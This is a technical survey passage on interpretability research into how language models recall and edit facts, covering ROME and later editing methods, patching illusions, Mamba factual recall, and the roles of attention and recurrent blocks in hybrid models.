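Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested whether punctuation is necessary and sufficient for solving puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a Gemma model and a 24-block DeepSeek model on these puzzles. They then zeroed a block's output at the full stops and the question mark to test necessity, and everywhere else to test sufficiency. The punctuation was both necessary and sufficient at five of GPT-2's 12 blocks, at one block in DeepSeek, and at none in Gemma.

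Part of the GPT-2 result is unsurprising, because the question mark ends the prompt. The model probably produces its answer there, so few other positions should matter by the last blocks. More surprisingly, at block 4 accuracy was high when Chauhan and colleagues kept only the question mark's vector, but low when they zeroed only the full stops, which also leaves the question mark intact. With the full stops zeroed, accuracy fell as they kept more of the other tokens. They suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark's signal. Whether a vector is sufficient can therefore depend on what the other positions contain.

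### A matrix as a store of facts

The traces led Meng and colleagues to propose that middle MLPs recall facts at the subject's last token and that attention in later blocks copies them to the end of the prompt. To test this, they tried to change one fact by editing one weight matrix, using a method they call Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

The last matrix of an MLP, here W, turns a wide vector of neuron activations, k, into the vector v that the MLP adds to the stream. W can be thought of as a store that returns the value v for the key k. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes these steps:

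1. It computes the subject's key k* by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random openings.
2. It uses gradient descent to find a value v* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that token. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that the matrix returns v* for k*.

The third step has an exact formula:

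```
W' = W + Λ u^T
u  = C^{-1} k*
Λ  = (v* − W k*) / (u^T k*)
```

C is an average of k k^T over keys from Wikipedia text. For any other key k, the edit changes the output by Λ times the dot product of u and k. Multiplying by C^{-1} gives the u that keeps these side effects smallest on average.

Suppose that keys and values have two numbers each, and that the first number of a value favours "Seattle" and the second favours "Paris". The Space Needle has the key (1, 1), and Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, has the key (0, 1). The original matrix returns (1, 0) for both. If these two keys make up the whole sample, with C as their sum (its scale makes no difference), the edit is

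```
W  = [ 0  1 ]     C = [ 1  1 ]     u = (1, 0)     W' = [ −1  1 ]
     [ 0  0 ]         [ 1  2 ]     Λ = (−1, 1)         [  1  0 ]
```

W' returns (0, 1) for the Space Needle and still returns (1, 0) for the market. Without C, u would be (1, 1), and W' would still map the Space Needle to Paris but would return (0.5, 0.5) for the market, halfway between the two cities. A real matrix handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so even with C an edit has some side effects.

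The change to W is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so the rows of the change are all multiples of one another. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify the edited layer.

### Efficacy, generalization and specificity

For testing edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of almost 22,000 false statements to insert into a model. They score an edit in three ways, each as a percentage of cases:

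- Efficacy: the new answer is more probable than the old one on the original prompt.
- Generalization: the new answer is more probable on paraphrases of the prompt.
- Specificity: for similar subjects that share the old answer, such as other Seattle landmarks, the old answer is still more probable.

The table gives results for GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
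| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND (a second network predicts the weight change) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |

Only ROME does well on all three, but the scores only compare the probabilities of two answers. The new answer led the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt but by 62.7 on paraphrases, so the edit is less secure than one would expect from the score of 96.4. Fifteen volunteers found text from ROME-edited models more consistent with the new fact than text from the limited fine-tuning, but less fluent. An edit also works in only one direction. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is in Paris doesn't change which landmark it names for Seattle, and changing that takes a separate edit.

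### Editing methods in 2025 and 2026

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from the same research group, spreads the change over several neighbouring blocks and can insert many facts at once. The later AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should leave a sample of existing knowledge unaffected.

Newer evaluations have exposed failures that did not show up in the original tests. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the usual editing tests with an evaluation meant to resemble real use. On QAEdit, a question-answering dataset, ROME's success rate on edited facts in a Llama-2 chat model fell from 95.5% to 58.5%, and MEMIT's fell from 92.9% to 55.2%. On CounterFact, ROME's rate fell less, from 99.6% to 83.6%. Each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model, so damage from earlier edits can't explain the drop.

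Repeated editing can also damage a model's general abilities. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports results for five combinations of model and editing method after 1,000 edits in a row. Three had fallen to about chance on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%: AlphaEdit on a Qwen model (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.3%) and aggressive fine-tuning on Mistral (21.3%). MEMIT on Qwen still scored 60.5%. The standard editing scores didn't reveal the collapse, because edit success stayed at 100% in all these runs and answers about neighbouring subjects looked normal. The researchers estimated MEMIT's version of C from fewer samples than its developers recommend, which could have made its side effects worse.

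Editing a fact should also change a model's answers to questions that depend on it. If a person's country of birth is edited, for example, the model's answer about the capital of their birth country should change too, but its answer about their profession should not. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes such tests on edited Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models, which correctly answered only 41 to 65% of questions about the subject's other properties. These scores are too rough for ranking methods because they cover only edits that passed an initial check, and the number that passed varied widely between conditions.

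### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits generalized best at the last subject token and in the middle blocks, which seemed to confirm the traces. They had compared averages over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether the trace of an individual fact predicts where that fact is easiest to edit.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 blocks, and edited each fact at nine depths. It measured success as the gain in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible gain. At block 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other depths it was near zero. The choice of block explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

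ROME scored above 96% on average at every depth tested except the last block, so the traces had little variation to predict. But the result held for paraphrases, side effects, a second dataset and other editing methods. Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks that should suit tracing better, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model produce it from the same noisy input that tracing uses. On these tasks, the traces explained at most 3.2% more of the variation.

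Their explanation is that many blocks could store a given fact, though only some do, so an edit at one block can override what the other blocks contribute. They find this surprising because later blocks depend on the right input from earlier ones. It is less surprising given how well transformers tolerate swaps between neighbouring middle blocks. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP could hold any fact equally well. On that view, tracing and editing measure different things, and a successful edit is not evidence that the fact was stored in the edited matrix.

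### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how an edit can work in a block that plays no part in recalling the fact. Subspace patching replaces a vector's component along one chosen direction and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. That direction can combine two parts, neither of which changes the output when patched alone. One part differs between prompts but has no effect on later computation. The other would affect the output if it changed, but it stays constant on real inputs. Patching along the combined direction uses the difference in the first part to change the second, which changes the output.

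Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x:

```
h = (x, 0, x)
y = 2 h_2 + h_3
```

The first hidden number has no effect on y, and the second is always zero. Suppose the input is 1, so h = (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches from a run with input 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0). The patched vector is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, just as if the patch had changed the real signal in h_3, although h_3 is still 1.

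Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink, the model names Mary as the recipient. Earlier research had found that the MLP in block 8 contributes little to this prediction. An optimization procedure found a direction in that MLP's activations that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Patching the MLP's entire activation, which includes that direction, slightly increased the preference.

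MLPs have room for many such directions. The last matrix of this one maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the component in those dimensions from the patching direction, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is little evidence of what the MLP learned.

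ROME can work in a similar way. In the Space Needle example, W multiplied the first number of every key by zero and always output zero for the second number. The edit reads the first number and writes to the second. The two landmarks' keys contained a difference that the original matrix didn't use but the edit could. A real MLP also receives information about the subject from the stream, even if it doesn't use it. For blocks 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues constructed interventions along a single direction that closely matched ROME's edits. Without the components that W ignores, the interventions' success score fell below 0.001.

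An edit that works through a dormant pathway is fine if the goal is only to change a fact, but its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in that pathway.

### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the patching result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that real representations usually include components that later computation ignores, so a test that removes those components will also rule out good explanations.

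Wu and colleagues show this with the same tiny network. The third hidden number, h_3, is built to carry the signal, and patching it from 1 to 5 gives an output of 5. But part of its direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching along the remaining part alone gives an output of only 1.8. The test for illusions therefore flags the real signal as an illusion. Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the direction in GPT-2's MLP made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a single one can matter without changing the answer by itself.

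The criticism of the test is sound, and it also weakens the ROME analysis, which relies on removing the ignored components. But it doesn't explain why patching the whole MLP activation fails. In factual recall experiments, Makelov and colleagues again found MLPs where patching along one direction changed the answer but patching the full activation did almost nothing. Either the MLP has no real role in the recall, or it contains two signals that cancel almost exactly. They think it unlikely that signals cancel in every MLP where they find such a direction, but they can't rule it out for any particular MLP.

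They advise patching directions in the residual stream, which every later block takes as input. In GPT-2 Small, patching a direction found there removed 140.7% of the preference, enough to reverse it on average. Without the component that has no effect on the relevant attention heads, the direction still removed 127.5%. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses subspaces that vary nearly independently, so that combining parts from different prompts is less likely to create an unnatural vector.

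### Where Mamba recalls facts

Mamba has no attention or MLP sublayers, so it is a good test of whether these patterns depend on the transformer. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared the 64-block Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size. For the corrupted run, they swapped the prompt's subject instead of adding noise. In a prompt about the sport that Michael Jordan played, for example, they replaced his name with Pelé's. Both prompts are natural text, so the patch is less likely to put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

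Averaged over 400 facts, the map for Mamba resembles the one for GPT. Restoring the stream matters at the last subject token in early and middle blocks, and at the last prompt token in late blocks. In Mamba, restoring the last prompt token has a negligible effect up to block 46 and brings back almost the whole answer after that. The same transition is less sharp in Pythia.

The parts of a Mamba block have less distinct roles than attention and MLPs do in a transformer. The recurrence's output, like attention, has a strong effect only at the end of the prompt. The gate has a somewhat larger effect at the subject, but that effect is weak. No part matches a transformer's MLPs, which have a strong effect at the subject and little effect at the end.

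Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the output projection, W_out, is important at the subject, because restoring the block's whole output has a larger effect than expected from restoring the recurrence and the gate separately. This inference is doubtful, because the extra effect could instead come from the block multiplying the two signals together before W_out. For example, if restoring both signals at the subject raises each from 0 to 1, their product also rises to 1, but restoring either one alone leaves the product at 0.

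### Rank-one edits in Mamba

ROME only needs a matrix that maps keys to values, and a Mamba block has three large ones. W_x feeds the recurrence, W_z feeds the gate, and W_out produces the block's contribution. Sen Sharma and colleagues edited each of them in every block, using 2,000 CounterFact examples. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity, so a low value for any one of these lowers it sharply.

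All three matrices accept edits with high scores over a range of early and middle blocks, but the scores vary differently with depth:

- W_x generalizes poorly in the early blocks.
- W_z generalizes well in the early blocks, but its efficacy and generalization drop suddenly at some middle blocks. Its overall score falls after about block 43.
- W_out gives the best results, with good generalization from the early blocks onwards. It also declines after about block 43.

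The best range of blocks in Mamba is similar to the range where edits to Pythia's MLPs work. Another experiment indicates that blocks 43 to 48 carry information about the subject to later tokens. This likely explains the decline after block 43, since a change at the subject's position after that transfer comes too late.

Three different matrices are easy to edit, which is another reason not to treat a successful edit as proof that the edited matrix stored the fact. Dormant pathways could explain the results for W_out, which halves the width of its input, so at least half of the input dimensions have no effect on its output. They can't work the same way in W_x and W_z, which double the width, so every input direction affects their output unless they are degenerate. A rank-one edit can still add a response to the subject's key in these matrices, but it has to reuse directions that already affect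 the output.

### Cutting the flow between two tokens

In a transformer, researchers can test whether information moves directly from one token to another by setting one attention weight to zero, a method called attention knockout. It was the hardest of the transformer methods to transfer to Mamba, which has no such weights. But the recurrence can be written as a sum over earlier tokens. For the third token,

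```
y_3 = C_3 B_3 x_3 + C_3 A_3 B_2 x_2 + C_3 A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1
```

The coefficient of x_1 in y_3 works like an attention weight from the third token to the first. If A is 0.5 and B and C are 1 at every step, inputs of 4, 2 and 1 give outputs of 4, 4 and 3. Dropping the x_1 term from y_3 lowers y_3 from 3 to 2 but leaves y_2 at 4, so it cuts only the link from the first token to the third. Setting x_1 to zero would also lower y_2.

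Sen Sharma and colleagues tried subtracting single terms and found that Mamba-2.8B could often still use the token they had cut off. They attribute this to the short convolution before the recurrence, which mixes each token into the signal at the next three positions. A nonlinear function follows the convolution, so the leaked information is hard to subtract. They therefore replaced a token's input to the recurrence with an average value, which blocks the token's path to all later tokens.

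Blocking the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the answer in two ranges of blocks. In the early range, the model probably combines these tokens into one name, and in blocks 43 to 48 it passes on what it has recalled. Blocking the other tokens in early and middle blocks cut the probability by up to half.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to cutting single links, setting their coefficients to zero in nine consecutive blocks at a time. They measured the effect on 672 facts that all their main models got right. Cutting the links from the subject to the last token in the later middle blocks clearly lowered the probability of the answer in Mamba, Mamba-2 and GPT-2. In Mamba, some information still passes through the convolution, so a small drop doesn't show that the model doesn't need the information, though a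 large drop is good evidence that the link matters.

The models differ in how they use the other tokens. GPT-2 depends on the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", mainly in its early blocks, whereas the Mamba models depend on them in later blocks. Sen Sharma and colleagues found the effect in early and middle blocks, but they blocked the path to every later token, while Endy and colleagues blocked only the path to the last one. The two findings could both hold if Mamba first combines the relation's words with one another and later sends the result to the last token.

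In the original Mamba and in Falcon-Mamba, preventing the last token from receiving its own input through the recurrence in the final blocks raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been. This result remains unexplained. Removing information shouldn't raise the probability that much, so the edit probably also disturbs the output in some other way.

Endy and colleagues also sorted the channels of the recurrence by how fast their memory decays. Cutting the slowest-decaying third had almost the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting the fastest third had little effect. This suggests that a minority of channels carry most of the information about the subject, although some difference is inevitable because a signal that fades within a few tokens can't reach the end of the prompt.

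### Steering a state space model

The main direct test of steering in a state space model is the one by Paulo and colleagues, who added vectors to Mamba's stream and to its recurrent state. A vector added to the stream affects later tokens only if the following blocks pass it on. A change in the recurrent state reaches later tokens directly, but it fades. If d is the change at token t, then the block's output at a later token q changes by

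```
C_q^T A_q A_{q-1} … A_{t+1} d
```

With a decay factor of 0.9 per token, 12% of a change to the state is left after 20 tokens, compared with 82% for a factor of 0.99. A steering vector for the state should therefore last longest in the slowly decaying channels. Endy and colleagues found most of the information about the subject in those channels, but they didn't test steering.

Sen Sharma and colleagues describe a way to steer a single fact. For each kind of relation, such as a company and its headquarters, they approximate the model's path from the subject's vector s to the answer's vector o with a linear map:

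```
o ≈ β J s + b
```

J is the model's Jacobian averaged over five examples, b is an average offset, and β is a scaling factor. Inverting J gives the change to s that should produce a different answer, J^{-1}(o* − o), where o* is the vector for the new answer. The forward map gave the right answer for more than half of a relation's facts in only 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. It did badly in both models when a relation had many possible answers, so this kind of steering is likely to work only for simpler relations.

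## What attention blocks and recurrent blocks do in hybrid models

A hybrid model has two kinds of token mixer, attention and recurrent, so a researcher can switch off every mixer of one kind and see which abilities disappear. Such experiments have led to two claims that seem to conflict. One is that only attention performs retrieval, which means finding particular details earlier in the text. The other is that the recurrent mixers matter most for predicting text. Researchers later traced a single retrieval through the model's layers and found that both kinds of mixer were involved.

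### Retrieval without attention

*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) tested three hybrids. RecurrentGemma-2B and RecurrentGemma-9B repeat a pattern of two recurrent blocks and one attention block, and their attention covers only the latest 2,048 tokens. Jamba-Mini-1.6 has one attention block in every eight, and its attention covers the whole text.

They used a "needle in a haystack" test. The needle was a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco, and the haystack was a collection of unrelated essays. They put the needle at ten depths in prompts of ten lengths, up to 4,096 tokens, and asked the model about San Francisco. An answer that reproduced only fragments of the sentence got partial credit.

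Michalak and Abreu kept the heads with the most concentrated attention weights and set the output of the others to zero. In the main version of the experiment, they did this only while the model wrote its answer, after it had read the prompt with all heads working. With no heads left, all three models scored 0%. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, which is meant to help recurrent models, did not restore retrieval. Jamba needed few heads. Michalak and Abreu describe its retrieval as near-perfect with 5 of 32 heads, or about 15%, though elsewhere in the paper they say retrieval collapses at six heads.

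They also measured what Jamba lost on two broader benchmarks.

| Heads kept | Loss on MMLU | Loss on GLUE (basic language understanding) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 32 | about 6 points | 9.1 points |
| None | about 42 points | 6.6 points |

Jamba did slightly better on GLUE with no attention than with a little, which Michalak and Abreu take as a sign that their method sometimes keeps the wrong heads.

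They conclude that the recurrent blocks contribute nothing to retrieval. But they manipulated only attention, and a score of 0% without it shows only that attention is necessary. Retrieval that needed both attention and the recurrent blocks would also fail without attention. One of their results suggests that other parts of the model do contribute. In RecurrentGemma-2B, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 68.8% when they blocked all attention while the model read the prompt and restored it for the answer. The vectors that attention then searched must have come from the embeddings, the recurrent blocks and the MLPs. This model's results are hard to interpret overall, though, because removing even a few attention heads both while it read the prompt and while it wrote the answer cut its score to 20%.

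### Gathering and aggregating

A loss of 42 points on MMLU is surprising if MMLU tests knowledge and attention only does retrieval. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, explain it by the format of the test. Each question has four options labelled A to D, and the model has to answer with a letter, so it must find the label that belongs to the right option. They found that models do this in two steps:

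1. A gather head collects information from all the tokens of an option at the option's last token, the line break.
2. In a later block, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt attends to the line breaks, giving the most weight to the one for the right option.

Llama-3.1-8B still scored 66% on MMLU after it was cut down to its first 18 blocks, with only one head kept in each of the last two. Removing either of those heads lowered the score to about 25%, the same as guessing. The model's average on six other benchmarks, which score the text of each answer instead of a letter, stayed at 39% throughout.

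Pure recurrent models have the same mechanism, but it is less sharp, so they need more heads to do the same job. Bick and colleagues ranked heads by how much each mattered for looking up entries in a dictionary, then disabled the top 30. In the hybrid Zamba2, they disabled only attention heads.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 68.1 → 38.7 | 27.3 → 7.8 | 68.5 → 64.4 |
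| Zamba2-7B (hybrid) | 65.1 → 54.0 | 60.5 → 18.4 | 70.6 → 67.3 |
| Llamba-8B (Mamba-2) | 60.7 → 58.1 | not tested | 69.1 → 68.2 |

Bick and colleagues chose nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B for their effect on MMLU. Blocking these heads lowered the model's MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%. The heads were blocked only at the last token, so they could still gather information at earlier tokens. All the recurrent mixers kept running but did not make up for the loss.

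In another experiment, a version of Llamba in which each Mamba-2 block had separately learned to imitate a Llama block scored 33% on MMLU. Restoring Llama's original block 17, which contains two aggregate heads, raised the score to 50%, while restoring most other blocks made little difference or lowered it. Retrieval was similarly concentrated in the hybrid described in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), where 11 of 20 attention heads were critical but only 5 of 492 SSM heads were.

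These results support a narrower claim than Michalak and Abreu's. Attention does the final step of retrieval in a hybrid, but gathering could happen in either kind of block.

### Removing each kind of mixer

Borobia and colleagues removed recurrent mixers as well as attention, and measured perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Removed | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Falcon-H1-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.6 | 5.6 |
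| All recurrent mixers | 268,337 | 295 |
| All attention | 625 | 17.7 |

In both models, removing the recurrent mixers did far more damage than removing attention. The two columns are not comparable, because skipping one of Qwen's blocks also removes its MLP, while silencing one of Falcon-H1's parallel mixers leaves the MLP in place.

The two edits to Qwen also differ in size, since one removes 18 of its 24 blocks and the other removes 6. Falcon-H1 allows a fairer comparison because it has 36 mixers of each kind, and its recurrent mixers also matter more. The exact value of the largest number in the table isn't very meaningful. If Qwen3.5-0.8B has about as large a vocabulary as the later Qwen3.6, guessing evenly among all tokens would give a perplexity of about 248,000, and the model without its recurrent blocks would be predicting no better than such guessing.

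Removing either kind of block hurt benchmark performance about equally. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 48.9% to 25.0% without linear attention and to 21.4% without softmax attention, and its GSM8K score fell from 35% to zero in both cases. We can't tell from scores this close to chance which kind matters more. The gap was larger on HellaSwag, where Qwen fell from 51.6% to 26.8% without linear attention but only to 34.1% without softmax attention.

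### Random deletions and block 0

Removing many blocks harms any model, whatever the blocks do, so as a control Borobia and colleagues deleted random blocks from Qwen, using five random sets of 18 and five of 6. Perplexity averaged 1,748,920 for the sets of 18 and 41,154 for the sets of 6, both higher than when they removed the same number of blocks of one kind.

For the attention blocks, this conclusion depends on one of the five random sets of six blocks. That set included block 0 and gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged about 350. Block 0 is a linear-attention block, so removing the attention blocks always leaves it in place. Removing the six attention blocks gave a perplexity of 625, which is worse than the average for the four random sets without block 0. Four sets are a small sample, but they suggest that an attention block in this model matters at least as much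 for predicting text as a typical recurrent block.

Block 0 also makes an unusually large change to the stream, about twice the stream's original length, compared with about half for an average block. This fits the view of Lad and colleagues that the first block of a transformer works as an extension of the embedding. The large perplexity without linear attention is therefore due at least partly to block 0's position in the stack rather than its type of mixer.

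The other blocks also vary in importance. In Qwen, deleting attention block 15 lowered accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge more than any other single deletion, followed by deleting block 0. In Falcon-H1, silencing the recurrent mixers in the first third of the stack lowered MMLU from 56.8% to 25.5%, but silencing those in the last third lowered it only to 53.8%. This may help explain how Muñoz and colleagues could remove 24 SSM modules from Zamba2 with little loss in performance, since their search could avoid the essential ones.

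### Both results in the same models

Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on Qwen3.5 in *Balancing Memory Pathways*. They removed each kind of mixer and measured how much the average loss rose on questions that require retrieval from a given text and on ordinary text from books.

| Removed | Rise in loss, retrieval | Rise in loss, books |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 5.3 | 1.3 |
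| Recurrent mixers | 1.5 | 3.7 |

So the claims about retrieval and text prediction can both be true of the same model. But retrieval also suffers without the recurrent mixers. Loss on the retrieval questions rises by 1.5, which divides the probability of the right answer's tokens by about 4.5 on average.

Lee and colleagues also used a gentler edit that leaves every mixer running but controls how information passes from a document to a question about it. Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of questions correctly when information could pass through both attention and the recurrent state, 20.2% when it could pass only through attention, and 5.1% when it could pass only through the recurrent state. Attention alone worked best when the answer appeared word for word in the document, and less well when the model had to infer the answer or combine several pieces of evidence.

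The balance between attention and recurrent blocks depends partly on training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the attention-only score to 25.0% but left the recurrent-only score at 5.0%. Lee and colleagues added a training objective that hides the earlier text from attention, which forces the model to rely on its recurrent state. With the same total computation, average accuracy was 3.9 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning in Qwen3.5-4B and 5.2 points higher in a Nemotron-H model. The recurrent blocks could therefore carry more usable information than they did after ordinary training.

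Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, studied what kind of information the attention cache and the recurrent states each carry. After the model had read a context, they kept one and discarded the other. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-4B found the right dictionary entry 89% of the time, and with only the recurrent states it never did. It followed an instruction to answer in a particular language 70% of the time with only the recurrent states, but 1% of the time with only the cache.

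Discarding half of a model's memory could put it in a state that never occurs in normal use, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined memories from two contexts. For example, one context might contain a dictionary and an instruction to answer in French, and the other a different dictionary and an instruction to answer in German. Given the cache from the French context and the recurrent states from the German one, the model answers in German with the value from the French context's dictionary. This pattern held in every test of Qwen3.5-4B and in at least 99% of tests of Falcon-H1-3B, but in only about 72% of tests of the larger Falcon-H1-34B.

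The recurrent states seem to store the gist of a text. After a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B with only its recurrent states wrongly identified an associated word as being in the list 87% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated words.

A software bug can look like the failure to retrieve. Many public implementations ignore a restored recurrent state, without raising an error, if the question arrives as several tokens at once. The model then answers as if it had read nothing. Afendulev and colleagues found this bug in one model and checked every model for it before recording results.

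### A retrieval circuit with both kinds of block

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) traces how the recurrent blocks contribute to a successful retrieval. Each prompt contains a dictionary of eight pairs, such as cherry=steel and mango=wood, a question about one key, and the start of the answer, so the next token should be the value. The study used 100 prompts in each of three formats.

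Zeng and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Qwen3.5-9B, which has eight runs of three linear-attention blocks, each followed by one attention block. (They call each run a "block".) They first cut off the top of the stack at different depths. Retrieval accuracy stayed at chance until the remaining part included attention block 19, then jumped to about two thirds of the way from chance to the full model's score. They call this attention block a reader.

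They then made two kinds of edit to each run of linear-attention blocks. In a removal, they set the outputs of the run's token mixers to zero at every position and kept the MLPs. In an output transplant, they used two prompts with the same dictionary but questions about different keys. They copied the run's mixer outputs at the last token from one prompt (the donor) into the other (the host). If those outputs determine what is retrieved, the model should answer the donor's question.

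Two runs stood out:

- **Encode (blocks 0 to 2).** Removing this run lowered accuracy to 0.01, and removing the mixer of block 0 alone lowered it to 0.05, although every attention block was intact. Transplanting the run's output at the last token did nothing.
- **Address (blocks 16 to 18).** Removing this run left accuracy at 1.00. Transplanting its output made the model give the donor's answer in 0.99 of cases.

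The Encode run does something simple for this task. When Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a single linear map applied to each token separately, accuracy returned to 1.00. They also measured perplexity on WikiText-2.

| First run of Qwen3.5-9B | Retrieval accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.00 | 10.6 |
| Replaced by a linear map | 1.00 | 44.7 |
| Mixers set to zero, MLPs kept | 0.00 | 1,059 |
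| Removed entirely | 0.00 | about 60,000 |

A map that treats each token separately undoes more than four fifths of the rise in loss from removing the run of blocks. Such a map can't carry information between positions, so most of the damage comes from losing a conversion of the token vectors, and little from losing memory. If the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B is similar, losing this conversion also explains much of the damage that Borobia and colleagues caused by removing its linear-attention blocks.

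### How the Address run selects an entry

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the Address run affects the reader's query at the last token or its attention keys at the dictionary entries. They computed the queries and keys with and without the run, then combined queries from one condition with keys from the other. The reader attended most to the right entry in every prompt when only the keys were computed without the run, but in only about half of the prompts when only the query was. The recurrent blocks thus help build the query that attention uses for the lookup.

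The recurrent states of blocks 16 to 18 contain the information about which key to look up. Zeng and colleagues processed the donor and host prompts up to the second-last token, copied the donor's recurrent states for these blocks into the host, and let the host process its own last token. This redirected 99% of the answers. Copying the donor's input to these blocks at the last token, while keeping the host's recurrent states, redirected none.

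The three blocks in the run produce the effect together. Transplanting the output of any one of them redirected no answers, and the same was true in Qwen3.5-0.8B. But in Granite-4.0-1B, transplanting block 23 alone redirected 93% of answers. Patching Qwen one block at a time would therefore have missed the Address run.

### Why removal does nothing and a transplant changes the answer

The removal and transplant results for the Address run are consistent if later runs carry a weaker version of the same signal. Suppose the Address run adds 10 to the score of the key in the question and later runs add a total of 2. In a prompt about "mango", removing the Address run leaves "mango" ahead by 2, so the answer stays the same. Transplanting the run's output from a prompt about "banana" adds 10 to "banana", while later runs still add only 2 to "mango", so the answer changes.

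The measurements support this explanation. Without the Address run, the share of the reader's attention on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and the right answer's lead over an alternative shrank from 23.8 to 11.6 logits. Later attention blocks still found the value, which is another case of self-repair that measuring accuracy alone would have missed. In one of the other prompt formats, removing the run did lower accuracy, to 0.76.

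Smaller models have less to fall back on. The table gives results for six Qwen3.5 models, averaged over the three formats.

| Model | Address runs | Attention blocks they guide | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 1 | 3 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 1 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 1 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
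| 35B-A3B | 3 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In the four smaller models, the first reader passes its result on, so a single Address run guides all three readers. In the two largest, different runs guide different readers. No single run can redirect the answer, so Zeng and colleagues had to transplant the runs together.

Size alone does not determine how much a model depends on its Address runs. The 35B-A3B model, a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, lost most of its accuracy without them, while the 27B model lost none. Even in the smaller Granite-4.0-7B, redirecting most answers took two runs: transplanting the first alone redirected at most 6% of answers, while transplanting both redirected 90% to 100%. Zeng and colleagues also exchanged Address runs between Qwen and Granite, which tests whether the two models use compatible representations.

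### How far the accounts conflict

Michalak and Abreu's finding that hybrids can't retrieve without attention holds up well, but their claim that recurrent blocks contribute nothing does not hold for the models that Zeng and colleagues tested. Switching off recurrent mixers in those models destroyed retrieval even with all attention intact. In the smallest Qwen and Granite models, this happened in the Address run as well as the Encode run.

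Perplexity reflects the average loss over all tokens, and most tokens in an encyclopedia article or a novel do not require the model to find one exact detail far back in the text. A mixer can therefore be essential for retrieval and still have a modest effect on perplexity. The phrase "attention retrieves and recurrence predicts" fairly summarizes which tests each mixer affects most, but it poorly describes how a hybrid answers a question.

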